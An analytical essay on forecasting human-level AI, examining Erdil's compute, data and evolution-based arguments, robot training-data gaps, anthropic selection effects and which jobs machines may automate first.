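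Training language models on text closer to a child's experience has not reliably improved them. Models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed conversation got the same BLiMP score as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another experiment, models trained on child-oriented text did better. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) cites work that also found no consistent benefit across English, French and German.

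Better designs have helped more. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entries changed the network's architecture or training objective, but no 2025 entry at the 100-million-word limit beat the previous year's winning design. Some entries matched a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, so the last few points on that test may depend little on the amount of training text. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they still scored below both Llama and people.

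Given a child's data, the machine does worse than the child, but it also uses far less compute, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure the algorithm gap. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Charpentier and colleagues trained a GPT-BERT with 120 million parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeated passes over the same text, which comes to roughly 10^18 FLOP. By Erdil's figures, a five-year-old's brain has performed about 1.6 × 10^23, over a hundred thousand times as much. Frontier language models have more than enough compute, but they train on thousands of times too many words. A fair comparison would match both the child's words and the child's compute, and it isn't obvious how to use 10^23 FLOP on 100 million words without the model simply memorising them.

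Images are harder to compare, because children see continuous motion and choose where to look. BabyLM's text-and-image division supplies 2.9 million pictures, and someone who looked at one every second for sixteen hours a day would finish them in fifty days. Full-sized models train on much more. *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, gives an estimate that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view what large vision-language models train on. That is over three thousand times Erdil's thirty years, so his data condition is easy to meet for tasks that consist of text and pictures.

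### Robots have much less to learn from

A robot has to learn which movements to make, so its training data must pair what its cameras saw with what its motors did. The internet contains almost no data of this kind. It usually comes from teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot by remote control through a task such as folding a towel, while the robot records how every joint moves. The largest such dataset that Goldberg knew of in August 2025 contained about one year of recordings. He wrote that, at that rate, collecting a robot dataset the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

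He meant this as a measure of the problem, not a forecast, and he considered two shortcuts. Simulated practice works well for robots that fly or walk, but much less well for handling objects, because friction and small deformations are hard to model and an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube holds some 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people using their hands, but software can't yet recover precise finger movements from a flat picture. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026) discusses the same difficulties. Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs and saving the data they record. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years by sorting parcels.

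Erdil's standard is as much experience as one person gets, which is far less than a dataset the size of the internet. Someone who is awake for sixteen hours a day accumulates about 175,000 waking hours by the age of thirty, and robot data has grown quickly by that standard. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used around 20,000 hours from nine kinds of two-armed robot. In July 2026, Xiaomi (2026) announced a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of object handling, which people had recorded with hand-held grippers instead of robots. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* describes a claim by Dyna Robotics that it used a million hours of first-person video from wearable cameras.

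| Source of the data | Amount | In waking human years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest teleoperation set known to Goldberg, 2025 | about 1 year | 1.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, two-armed robots | 20,000 hours | 3.4 |
| Xiaomi, hand-held grippers | over 100,000 hours | 17 |
| Ambi Robotics, parcel sorting | 22 years | 33 |
| Dyna Robotics, video of people | 1,000,000 hours | 171 |

Erdil wrote in March 2025 that developers could get human-scale data "on most tasks", which was true for text and pictures but not for skilled manual work. In 2026 the gap in hours between machines and people is smaller for manual work. People spend much of their waking time not handling anything, so 100,000 hours of object handling alone may be more than most thirty-year-olds have had.

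Comparing hours of experience makes robTraining data look better than it is, though. Ambi's 22 years of data come entirely from handling parcels. Video of people doesn't record how hard they gripped or what they felt, and a hand-held gripper doesn't work like a hand. A child also sees the results of its own mistakes and tries again at once, while a robot that learns from recordings mostly watches someone else succeed. Nobody has announced thousands of hours of data from robots working under sinks. A trainee plumber doesn't need thousands of hours either, but starts with about eighteen years of general practice in using a human body.

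The models trained on these collections still fail often. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* succeeded 57.6% of the time on the simulated benchmark RoboCasa365, up from a previous best of 46.6%. Xiaomi says that scarce data, "more than anything else", has held robot models back. CnTechPost's *Agibot's new dataset aims to push robots out of lab* (2026) reports a similar complaint that the humanoid-robot industry still had only on the order of 100,000 hours of data, too little for complex physical work.

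Dyna's experiment gives some idea of how much video would be enough. The company trained the same model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million hours. After some further training on robots, its overall scores on a set of 14 tasks were 20%, 28%, 45% and 53% respectively. On one task, turning a key in a lockbox, the model scored zero at every size up to 100,000 hours and 90% at a million. These are the company's own figures, and a single task proves little. But if they hold up, the model never turned the key after training on 100,000 hours of video, the equivalent of seventeen waking years, though children learn to do it much younger. With more video and the same algorithm, it usually succeeded.

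### Does it follow that the algorithms are worse?

Erdil concludes by elimination that the brain has better algorithms than current systems. He doesn't think this is true of every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them.

At six operations per connection per example, a network that used all of its 10^14 connections on every example would use up 10^24 FLOP after fewer than two billion examples. Language models are trained on trillions of tokens. Erdil guesses that the brain gets by on so little because only a small part of it is active at a time, and because it generates some of its own training data and concentrates on what is most worth learning.

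The argument by elimination is valid only if one system has all the resources at once. Grok 4 shows that a developer can afford 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but it is a language model. Nobody has reported using nearly that much compute to train a robot, and it isn't clear that anyone could use it productively with so few recordings to learn from. So for sink repair, developers have matched the brain's compute only in the sense that they could pay for it. The argument is stronger for office work, because Grok 4 has both the compute and the text and still fails at some of what an ordinary employee does.

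The brain estimate could also be wrong. For the lifetime estimate to exceed Grok 4's training compute, the brain would have to perform at least 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, which is 500 times Erdil's central figure and 50 times his highest. That would be a large error, but his figure does assume that a connection does about as much work as one multiplication and addition each time it fires. If AI systems fail tasks because they lack compute, their performance on those tasks should keep rising as developers add compute and change nothing else. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and scores in BabyLM's text-only divisions in 2025, but those models were so small that the result is little evidence about training at the scale of a brain.

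Another possibility is that machines have enough data but of the wrong kind. Researchers can test this by keeping the hours of recordings fixed and changing their content, for example by adding touch and force, or a robot's own failed attempts. If a robot then learns to loosen a nut it could not loosen before, its algorithm was adequate. For grammar, the mixed results with child-directed speech suggest that choosing different text would not solve the problem, but they do not show whether adding sound, sight and conversation would.

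Inherited knowledge is the hardest of these explanations to distinguish from Erdil's own. He could reply that his third condition already covers it, since that condition includes any training procedure small enough to fit in the genome, instincts included. The difference still matters to a forecaster, because somebody has to invent a better learning rule, whereas a machine may be able to learn the equivalent of inherited knowledge from other data, as Dyna's model may have done by watching many hands before it encountered the lockbox.

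One test would be to make people's prior knowledge useless, for instance with a video game redrawn so that nothing in it looks like a ladder, a wall or an enemy. If human players then needed as much practice as a machine, their usual speed would come from prior knowledge rather than a better way of learning. This test can't show whether they were born with that knowledge or acquired it as children. Researchers have to study newborn animals or babies to find that out.

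If the obstacle to a task is a lack of data, a forecaster can track the growing number of recorded hours, even while every robot scores zero on the task. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, the forecaster has nothing comparable to count and has to estimate the probability that someone will discover one.

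## Putting a probability on finding the algorithm

Erdil measures the search for a better algorithm in FLOP, as he does training. Evolution found the brain's way of learning after some amount of computation, and AI researchers may find one as good after an amount that nobody yet knows. Erdil sets the lower limit for that amount at the computation developers had used on AI by March 2025, since that had not been enough. He sets the upper limit at 10^45 FLOP, his upper bound on the useful computation in all of evolution. He gives every order of magnitude between these limits the same probability, which makes the distribution log-uniform.

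He thought developers had probably spent between 10^26 and 10^30 FLOP so far, and would multiply that total by about a thousand by the end of the decade. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude. From 10^30 there are 15 orders of magnitude left below the upper limit, so the chance of finding the right algorithm within the next three is 3/15, or 20%. From 10^26 there are 19 left, and the chance is 3/19, or 16%. In general:

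chance of success = log10(growth in spending) / log10(upper limit / spending so far)

Erdil halves the 20% to 10% in case the model is wrong. He treats the result as the chance of human-level AI by 2030 because he thinks developers already have enough compute and data for most tasks.

Erdil doesn't explain why he divides by two. Halving would be right if the model had an even chance of being correct and human-level AI could not arrive by 2030 if the model was wrong. Someone who kept the even chance but saw a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 even if the model was wrong would end up at 15%. Erdil thinks the resulting 10% is too low because developers, unlike evolution, can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute and can spread the cost of a training run over every copy of the system they deploy. He expects these advantages to raise the probability significantly, but doesn't say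 by how much.

### Why the distribution is log-uniform

A uniform distribution over FLOP counts from 10^30 to 10^45 would put 99.9% of the probability above 10^42. The chance of success by 10^33 would be about one in a trillion. Erdil's 20% therefore depends almost entirely on his decision to spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude.

That is a natural choice for someone who doesn't know even the rough size of a quantity, and Erdil calls it conservative. But it isn't based on any observation of how algorithms get discovered. It also commits the forecaster to a view about later dates. The midpoint of the distribution is 10^37.5 FLOP. A thousandfold increase in five years is about fourfold a year, and if that pace continued, developers would reach the midpoint around 2037. That would require thirty million times as much compute as they used in 2025, so the even-odds date is probably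 later.

Other shapes for the distribution are just as defensible. Erdil writes that the search should take "much less" than 10^45 FLOP, yet his distribution makes the last three orders of magnitude as likely as the first three. Moving some probability from the top of the range to lower values would raise the chance of success by 2030. A forecaster who thinks the algorithm depends on several separate discoveries might instead move probability from the next few orders of magnitude to the middle of the range.

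### Does all AI compute count as search?

Erdil counts all the computation that developers have used. This is partly justified, because evolution tests brains over animals' lifetimes, and its total includes the computation that the brains performed during that time. Training runs are the nearest equivalent to those lifetimes. But a training run for a large language model tests one design, which is often only slightly different from the previous one, and running a model to answer customers' questions tests hardly anything new.

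If only 1% of the spending counts as search, the starting point falls from 10^30 to 10^28 and the chance becomes 3/17, or 18%. The share makes little difference as long as it stays constant. The growth rate of the compute that goes into genuinely new designs matters more, since the chance is 13% if that compute grows only a hundredfold by 2030 and 27% if it grows ten-thousandfold.

Erdil's lower starting point also looks too low, since Grok 4 alone, released a few months after his newsletter, took about five times as much compute. But starting from 10^27 instead of 10^26 raises the probability only slightly, to 17%.

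A more serious objection is that FLOP may be the wrong unit. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), a draft that reviews criticisms of evolutionary estimates, describes Jennifer Lin's version of this objection. She argues that evolution searched a much larger space of designs than AI researchers do. The brain's wiring is full of feedback loops and changes over an animal's life, and nobody knows how to specify the range of designs this allows. If the right algorithm lies outside the range that researchers explore, using more compute on the same kinds of network won't find it.

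Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argues along similar lines that progress comes from new paradigms. Running ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, on a vast computer would not have turned it into GPT-3. Carl Shulman and others replied that algorithmic progress has mostly depended on available compute, because researchers find the best algorithms for a given amount of compute fairly soon after they get it. Erdil's formula uses total compute to measure the progress of the search, which is reasonable if Shulman and the others are right, but compute follows that progress only loosely if Yudkowsky is right.

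### How much computation evolution used

Erdil had worked out the figure of 10^45 in a 2022 forum post, *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He started from the Landauer limit, a result in physics about the least energy that a computer must use to erase one bit of information. That energy is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. As Ahuja and Schmidt reconstruct the calculation, the Earth has about 4 × 10^24 joules a year to work with. At 3 kelvin, erasing a bit costs about 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the Earth could erase at most about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then made four deductions:

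- One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures (2 to 3 orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit (4 to 5).
- Most of the Earth's energy plays no part in evolution (2 to 3).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 (2).

Together these deductions come to between 10 and 13 orders of magnitude, which leaves 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP a year. Ahuja and Schmidt give 10^36, and a billion years at that rate makes 10^45 FLOP. The full range of deductions would give 10^43 to 10^46. Physicists know the Earth's energy budget well, but the other figures are mostly rough judgements, which Erdil chose so that the total would be safely large.

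Ahuja and Schmidt thought his estimate was too high. They replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which humans turn energy into computation, and got 6 × 10^40 FLOP using the rate for the brain and 2 × 10^40 FLOP using the rate for the whole body. They think even these figures err on the high side, since the average organism probably processes information less efficiently than a person does.

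Other estimates start from animals instead of energy. Ajeya Cotra, whose report on biological anchors forecasts when developers will be able to afford the compute for transformative AI, assumed an average population of 10^21 animals with neurons. She multiplied this by about 10^4 FLOP/s per animal, roughly the level of a nematode worm, and by 10^16 seconds to get 10^41 FLOP. A billion years is closer to 3 × 10^16 seconds, but the other uncertainties are much larger than a factor of three.

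Shulman and Bostrom estimated the number of neurons in all animals by multiplying 10^19 insects by a fruit fly's 10^5 neurons, then by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25. To simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year, a computer would have to run 10^9 times faster than life, so it would need 10^34 times the FLOP/s for one neuron. Very coarse models use 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron, simple ones about 1,000, an electrically realistic one 1.2 million, and the most detailed about 10^10.

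These inputs give a range of 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The paper gives 10^31 to 10^44, and doesn't explain why its lower end is a thousand times smaller than its inputs imply. Over a year of about 3 × 10^7 seconds, the published range comes to 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and correcting the lower end raises it to 3 × 10^41. Erdil's 10^45 is inside both ranges. The simple model of a neuron gives a total of 3 × 10^44, which is close to Erdil's figure even though he derived his from energy. This agreement is only slightly reassuring, because choosing another neuron model can move the total by several orders of magnitude in either direction.

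Counting animals and their neurons leaves out the computation needed to simulate their environment. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, suggested adding it, perhaps for an environment as detailed as the video game Minecraft or a model of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that running one such simulation for a billion years would take between 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP. That is far less than 10^41, though a single Minecraft world could not hold 10^21 animals. A blogger who allowed one FLOP per second for every atom in 10^10 people, and multiplied by a million for the rest of nature, estimated 10^60. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so Erdil's limit doesn't cap the computation an exact simulation would need. But engineers are unlikely to need an exact simulation, and Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial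 environment designed to reward intelligence would probably work better than a faithful copy of nature.

The next table shows how much Erdil's probability depends on the choice. It rounds each upper limit down to a power of ten and keeps his thousandfold growth.

| Upper limit (FLOP) | Basis | Chance from 10^30 | Chance from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^38 | Shulman and Bostrom, printed lower end | 37.5% | 25% |
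| 10^40 | Ahuja and Schmidt, energy use of a human body | 30% | 21% |
| 10^41 | Cotra, computation by animals | 27% | 20% |
| 10^45 | Erdil, the Earth's energy budget | 20% | 16% |
| 10^51 | Shulman and Bostrom, upper end | 14% | 12% |
| 10^60 | Simulation of every atom | 10% | 9% |

Although the upper limits differ by a factor of 10^22, the probabilities differ by less than a factor of four. A forecaster can therefore use the formula without settling how much computation evolution performed. But this stability is another consequence of the log-uniform distribution and doesn't show that 10% or 20% is right.

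### What engineers can skip

If developers start from 10^30 FLOP and Erdil is right about growth, they will have used about 10^33 by 2030. If evolution used 10^45, they can find the algorithm by then only if their search is at least a trillion times as efficient as evolution's. Erdil's 20% is in effect the probability that their search will be that efficient.

Shulman and Bostrom give many reasons to expect that engineers could find the algorithm with less computation than simulating evolution would take. Evolution had to produce the chemistry that powers a cell, whereas engineers can plug a computer into the mains. Much of natural selection was driven by competition between immune systems and parasites, which had nothing to do with intelligence. Mutations that have always been lethal keep occurring, because evolution has no way to use the fact that similar mutations tend to have similar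 effects. Natural selection doesn't even consistently favour intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and an animal that will probably die young gains little from being able to learn. Engineers can reward intelligence directly, set tests that get harder in small steps, and judge a design without simulating its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom couldn't estimate the total saving, and wrote that it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubted it would be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they calculated that even another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, would not let engineers rerun evolution by brute force.

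The largest reductions in computation now look unlikely. If engineers could find the algorithm with 10^15 times less computation than evolution used, 10^30 FLOP would have been enough, and on Erdil's higher estimate developers had already used that much without finding it. They may have been searching among the wrong designs, but in that case their search was not that efficient.

The log-uniform distribution already allows for savings of every size from nothing to a factor of 10^15, so subtracting an expected saving from the upper limit before applying the formula counts the same advantage twice. For example, subtracting ten orders of magnitude would lower the limit to 10^35 and raise the chance to 3/5, or 60%. This adjustment makes sense only for someone who is sure of a saving of that size.

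Engineers may lose part of their advantage on physical tasks. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if candidate designs had to practise in robot bodies in the real world, repeating important evolutionary developments could take millions of years, because nobody can speed up a real body. A search for a sink-repairing algorithm would need simulated pipes and nuts, and simulations model friction and contact poorly.

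A commenter on Erdil's 2022 post dismissed the evolutionary figure because deep learning has achieved so much with comparatively little computation. Erdil replied that the figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. He added that training compute had grown by six or seven orders of magnitude in ten years, and that the resulting gains were not strong evidence against human-level AI requiring around 10^40 FLOP.

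### Did evolution get lucky?

All of these upper limits assume that a search the size of evolution's normally succeeds. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in a million planets with life. Engineers who repeated the Earth's search would almost always fail. The inhabitants of the one successful planet would still find that evolution had produced them, and might conclude that intelligence evolves easily. This is an observation selection effect, because nobody is around to observe the failures. Erdil raised the problem himself in 2022 and feared that it might make the estimate worthless.

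Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules using a coin toss that determines how many people exist. Ten people exist if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Before you look at your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the number is between 1 and 10, heads becomes a hundred times as likely as tails, because heads puts everyone in those rooms and tails puts only one person in a hundred there. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities in which more people exist. You would therefore start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning that your room number is between 1 and 10 would make the two equally likely.

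The self-indication assumption almost removes the worry about luck. Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe in which intelligence usually evolves on planets with life to one in which it does so on only one planet in 10^1000. The first has far more observers, so the assumption makes it far more probable, and no realistic amount of biological evidence could reverse that. They acknowledge that some people will object to settling a biological question with almost no biological evidence. The assumption also requires anyone who assigns a nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. Erdil doesn't think the assumption is justifiable.

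Under self-sampling, we can't infer how hard it was for us to evolve from the fact that we did, because every evolved observer would find the same. Other facts about evolution are still informative, such as whether a necessary step also happened in other lineages, since observers are bound to find it only in their own. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

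This is good evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without exceptional luck. But the shared ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once, and its nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on. Shulman notes in slides on the same question that the animal evidence also allows for a hard step between the intelligence of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus and that of a human. No other species has reached human-level intelligence, although this may be partly because humans drove the nearest candidates to extinction.

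The timing of our evolution provides more evidence, some of it discouraging. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that we have no reason to expect the average time intelligence takes to evolve to be close to a planet's lifetime, and that it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, we would probably have appeared much earlier in the Earth's history. It is therefore probably far longer, which would make intelligence rare. Like Erdil, Carter starts without knowing the scale, but he has no upper limit like 10^45, and his conclusion is pessimistic.

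The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps could have been needed. Suppose intelligence requires n "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. Among planets where all n steps happen in time, the share that finish within the first fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. The Earth has used about 4.4 billion of roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, so f is 0.8. With three hard steps, 51% of successful planets would have finished this early. With seven, the share would be 21%, as Hanson calculated, and with fifty it would be about one in 70,000.

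On successful planets, the gaps between hard steps also tend to be about as long as the time from the last step to the end of the habitable period. For the Earth, that time is around a billion years. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Erdil argues that the change from ape to human was too quick to be a hard step at all. If most of what AI still lacks evolved in that period, luck hardly affects the estimate.

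We can learn little from the model about how hard each step was because, on planets where both happened in time, a step that takes ten billion years on average looks the same as one that takes a trillion. Some researchers doubt that there were any such steps. Ball (2025), in *We Might Not Be So Strange*, discusses work suggesting that the supposed hard steps were less improbable than Carter's argument implies.

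In the comments on *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Erdil estimated how large the correction for luck could be. He used Hanson's work on alien civilisations, which suggests that a civilisation might arise on about one planet in 10^20. Another commenter had pointed out that running many searches in parallel and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. In Hanson's model, the chance of success grows as the Nth power of the time available, where N is the number of hard steps, so a single search would need to run about 10^(20/N) times as long for roughly even odds. That is only 100 times as long with ten hard steps, but 10^10 times with two and 10^20 times with one.

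Ahuja and Schmidt put the likely correction at no more than six orders of magnitude. Raising Erdil's upper limit by that much, from 10^45 to 10^51, lowers the chance from 20% to 14%. Raising it by all twenty orders of magnitude, to 10^65, lowers the chance to 9%. The chance falls close to zero only if intelligence is far rarer than one planet in 10^20. If engineers had to repeat the Earth's search 10^1000 times, the upper limit would be 10^1045 and the chance about 0.3%. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the evidence is consistent even with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve, but that it rules out many of the ways this could be true. They think selection effects weaken the argument from evolution but do not severely damage it.

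### A claimed proof that learning cannot succeed

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases in practice. If the proof is sound, the probability Erdil estimates should be close to zero.

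Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the argument and then disputes it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. The proof concerns a learning method that receives examples of situations paired with human behaviour. The method must produce a program, no longer than a given length, that picks a suitable behaviour somewhat more often than chance. This is a very low standard for human-like cognition, so it would be remarkable if no method could meet it.

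To show that no fast learning method can exist, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. The solver receives examples labelled 0 or 1 and must decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Anyone with a fast learning method could solve the problem quickly by running the method on the examples and checking whether the resulting program beat chance. Since no fast solution should exist, no fast learning method should exist either.

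Guerzhoy objects that the labelled examples can follow almost any pattern, including patterns that have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore applies to a method that can learn everything, and computer scientists have long known that no such method is feasible. Human behaviour is far more regular. For example, a person playing chess makes legal moves. A method that exploits such regularities could learn human behaviour while failing on arbitrary data. Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would imply that it is intractable even to sort pictures into light and dark, or to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, which neural networks learned to do years ago.

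One could try to repair the proof by finding a human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, if a person encrypts messages with a secret key, no method could predict the output without the key. But failing to predict it wouldn't mean that a machine lacked human-like cognition. Guerzhoy says a repaired proof would need a precise definition of "human-like" and would probably have to deal with learning methods whose built-in assumptions suit the task, the way some neural networks' assumptions suit images. He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is tractable.

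His objection seems right, and the theorem as it stands gives a forecaster no reason to lower the probability. Evolution created human cognition, so either it used more computation than engineers can ever use or it was lucky. Erdil's wide range allows for the first possibility, and the correction for selection effects allows for the second.

### From the whole brain to a single task

Erdil's 10% is the chance of matching the human brain in general. A forecaster can treat it as a minimum for a single task, such as directing a sink repair, because a system that matched the brain at everything could do that too. The chance for one task may be much higher. Shulman and Bostrom mention chess programs, which beat people with algorithms that are hard to adapt to anything else, and somebody may find an equally narrow algorithm for repairing sinks.

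The minimum holds only if the system also has the data it needs, which is doubtful for sink repair. If a forecaster gives developers a 50% chance of having enough data by 2030, given the right algorithm, the 20% falls to 10% before any allowance for errors in the model.

The calculation can't show how far above the minimum a given task should be. Nobody knows how much of evolution's computation went into sight, grip or planning, and nobody has worked out how much of developers' compute goes into each. The calculation gives the same figure for loosening a corroded nut as for proving a theorem, so a forecaster needs other evidence to judge which task machines will manage first.

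## Ranking tasks by their evolutionary history

A forecaster can sometimes predict which of two tasks machines will manage first without knowing when they will manage either. Suppose that the brain's algorithm for loosening a nut is a million times as efficient as anything engineers have, and its algorithm for proving theorems is only ten times as efficient. Developers who make up for worse algorithms with more compute and data will close the tenfold gap first, whether their resources double every year or every decade. Nobody can measure such gaps for tasks that machines can't do, but some skills have been evolving for far longer than others, and that history may give a rough idea of which gaps are largest.

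### Moravec's paradox

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which few people can do in their heads. A child can point to each cat in a photograph, but Erdil notes that software didn't match people at picking out objects in pictures until the 2010s. AI researchers call this pattern Moravec's paradox, after a passage in Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In the passage, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was "difficult or impossible".

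Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution. The parts of the brain that handle sensing and movement evolved over about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. People are so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice the difficulty. They find reasoning hard because they are still bad at it, so a machine may match them fairly easily. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about chess, where a champion looks impressive partly because other people are so limited.

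### What Erdil adds to the explanation

Ranking skills by age alone gives some wrong predictions about which are hard for machines. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people can. Erdil therefore expects a skill to be hard for machines only if it is old and evolution selected for it strongly.

Both conditions matter because natural selection is slow. Even in a laboratory, where antibiotic resistance is extremely valuable to bacteria, resistant bacteria can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. Erdil argues that communication fails the second condition, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species does it badly. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees fails the first because it is too recent. Seeing, balancing and grasping meet both. Language also evolved recently,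 so Erdil isn't surprised that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots.

More time helps evolution improve an ability only if a better design is available. If evolution found the best way to grasp an object early on, the next hundred million years added nothing. Erdil acknowledges this gap and cites the poor performance of AI systems on some tasks as a reason to think that better designs existed. That is a little circular, because the theory is supposed to explain the poor performance.

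Erdil also expects machines to learn a task sooner if they can train on much more data about it than a person sees in a lifetime. This makes his version more plausible than Moravec's but harder to test, since he doesn't say how much data would offset a given amount of evolution.

### Measuring evolution by the gap between people

Nobody has a record of how strongly evolution selected for the abilities a plumber uses. Erdil instead compares how well the median person and the best people do a task after the same amount of training. The wider the gap, the earlier he expects machines to do the task.

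Erdil reasons that strong selection leaves little variation between people. Nobody's metabolism is genetically ten times as efficient as someone else's, but he thinks genes could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. He also uses this difference in variation to explain why Moravec's paradox surprises people. We tend to call a task hard when the best performers are far ahead of us, so we consider chess harder than language, and language harder than controlling our muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

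The comparison has to hold training constant, or the gap between a master plumber and an accountant would mostly reflect differences in practice. This is hard to do for the tasks Erdil cares about. Leading mathematicians, for example, may have started earlier and worked longer than typical ones. He also describes the evidence for large gaps between researchers as anecdotal.

The gap also depends on the unit of measurement. A runner who finishes marathons in half another's time is twice as good when measured by speed, but incomparably better when measured by races won, because the slower runner never beats them. A forecaster who compares mathematicians by theorems proved and plumbers by hours per repair is using different scales.

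The gap between the median and the best performers may be small because a task is simple rather than because of evolution. With a little practice, almost any adult can play tic-tac-toe without losing, so the median player is as good as the best. By Erdil's measure, the game should be among the last things a machine learns, but writing a program to play it is a beginner's exercise. Erdil warns that his measure doesn't always work and recommends it as one signal among many.

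Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, extended Erdil's reasoning to the whole US labour market. Three AI models read about 19,000 descriptions of work tasks and scored each from 0 to 2 on four factors:

- how much people differ in performance;
- how much digital training data exists;
- how far the work depends on knowledge that is hard to put into words;
- how large an algorithmic advantage the brain has.

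Schaal averaged the four with equal weight and counted an occupation's core tasks twice. Management, science and engineering ranked as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as the least. Riggers and power-line repairers ranked near the bottom.

The result closely matches Erdil's own ranking, which Schaal treats as support for the theory. But the models followed instructions Schaal had written from that theory, so the match shows that he applied it faithfully. He admits that the examples in those instructions may have influenced the scores for software. He hasn't compared the index with which jobs machines later took over, and because the index averages human differences with data, it's impossible to tell which of the two accounts for any predictive success.

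### Erdil's ranking of December 2024

Erdil named four kinds of work that he expected machines to do, wholly or in part, earlier than other work:

1. **The abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research.** The skill is new and people differ widely in it. The only obstacle he saw was a shortage of good data, which he thought developers could overcome by paying people to write examples and by generating more with AI.
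2. **Software engineering.** It has the same advantages, and far more training data.
3. **Art that needs no physical skill**, such as novels, music and digital images.
4. **The parts of senior management that people can do remotely.** He expected AI to make managers much more productive but not to take their posts, partly for legal and social reasons and partly because data would be very scarce.

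He expected jobs that demand complex perception and movement to take longer to automate, and named car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons as examples. He didn't mean all work done in person. Teachers and pharmacists mostly work face to face, but their jobs don't require much dexterity.

The list has no dates and doesn't put the four kinds of work in order. "In part" is also an easy standard to meet. A forecaster can still check whether machines have made more progress on the first group than on the second.

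AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. Planned Obsolescence (2026), a newsletter on AI forecasting, scored ten predictions its author made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By 13 August, several systems had earned full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year earlier, the systems that reached gold-medal standard had all failed the hardest problem. In the summer of 2026, AI agents also found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open research questions, and formal proof checkers confirmed them. An AI model compiled that count, so it may contain errors, but formal proof checking doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proof.

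In January the author gave only a 20% chance that AI would write a publishable paper for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue by the end of the year. By August it was unclear whether that had happened, because several people doubted that the agents could explain their results well enough. The evidence that AI can do research in general is also weaker than the evidence for mathematics. When Epoch AI had AI systems plan some of its own research, it would have rejected their work or sent it back.

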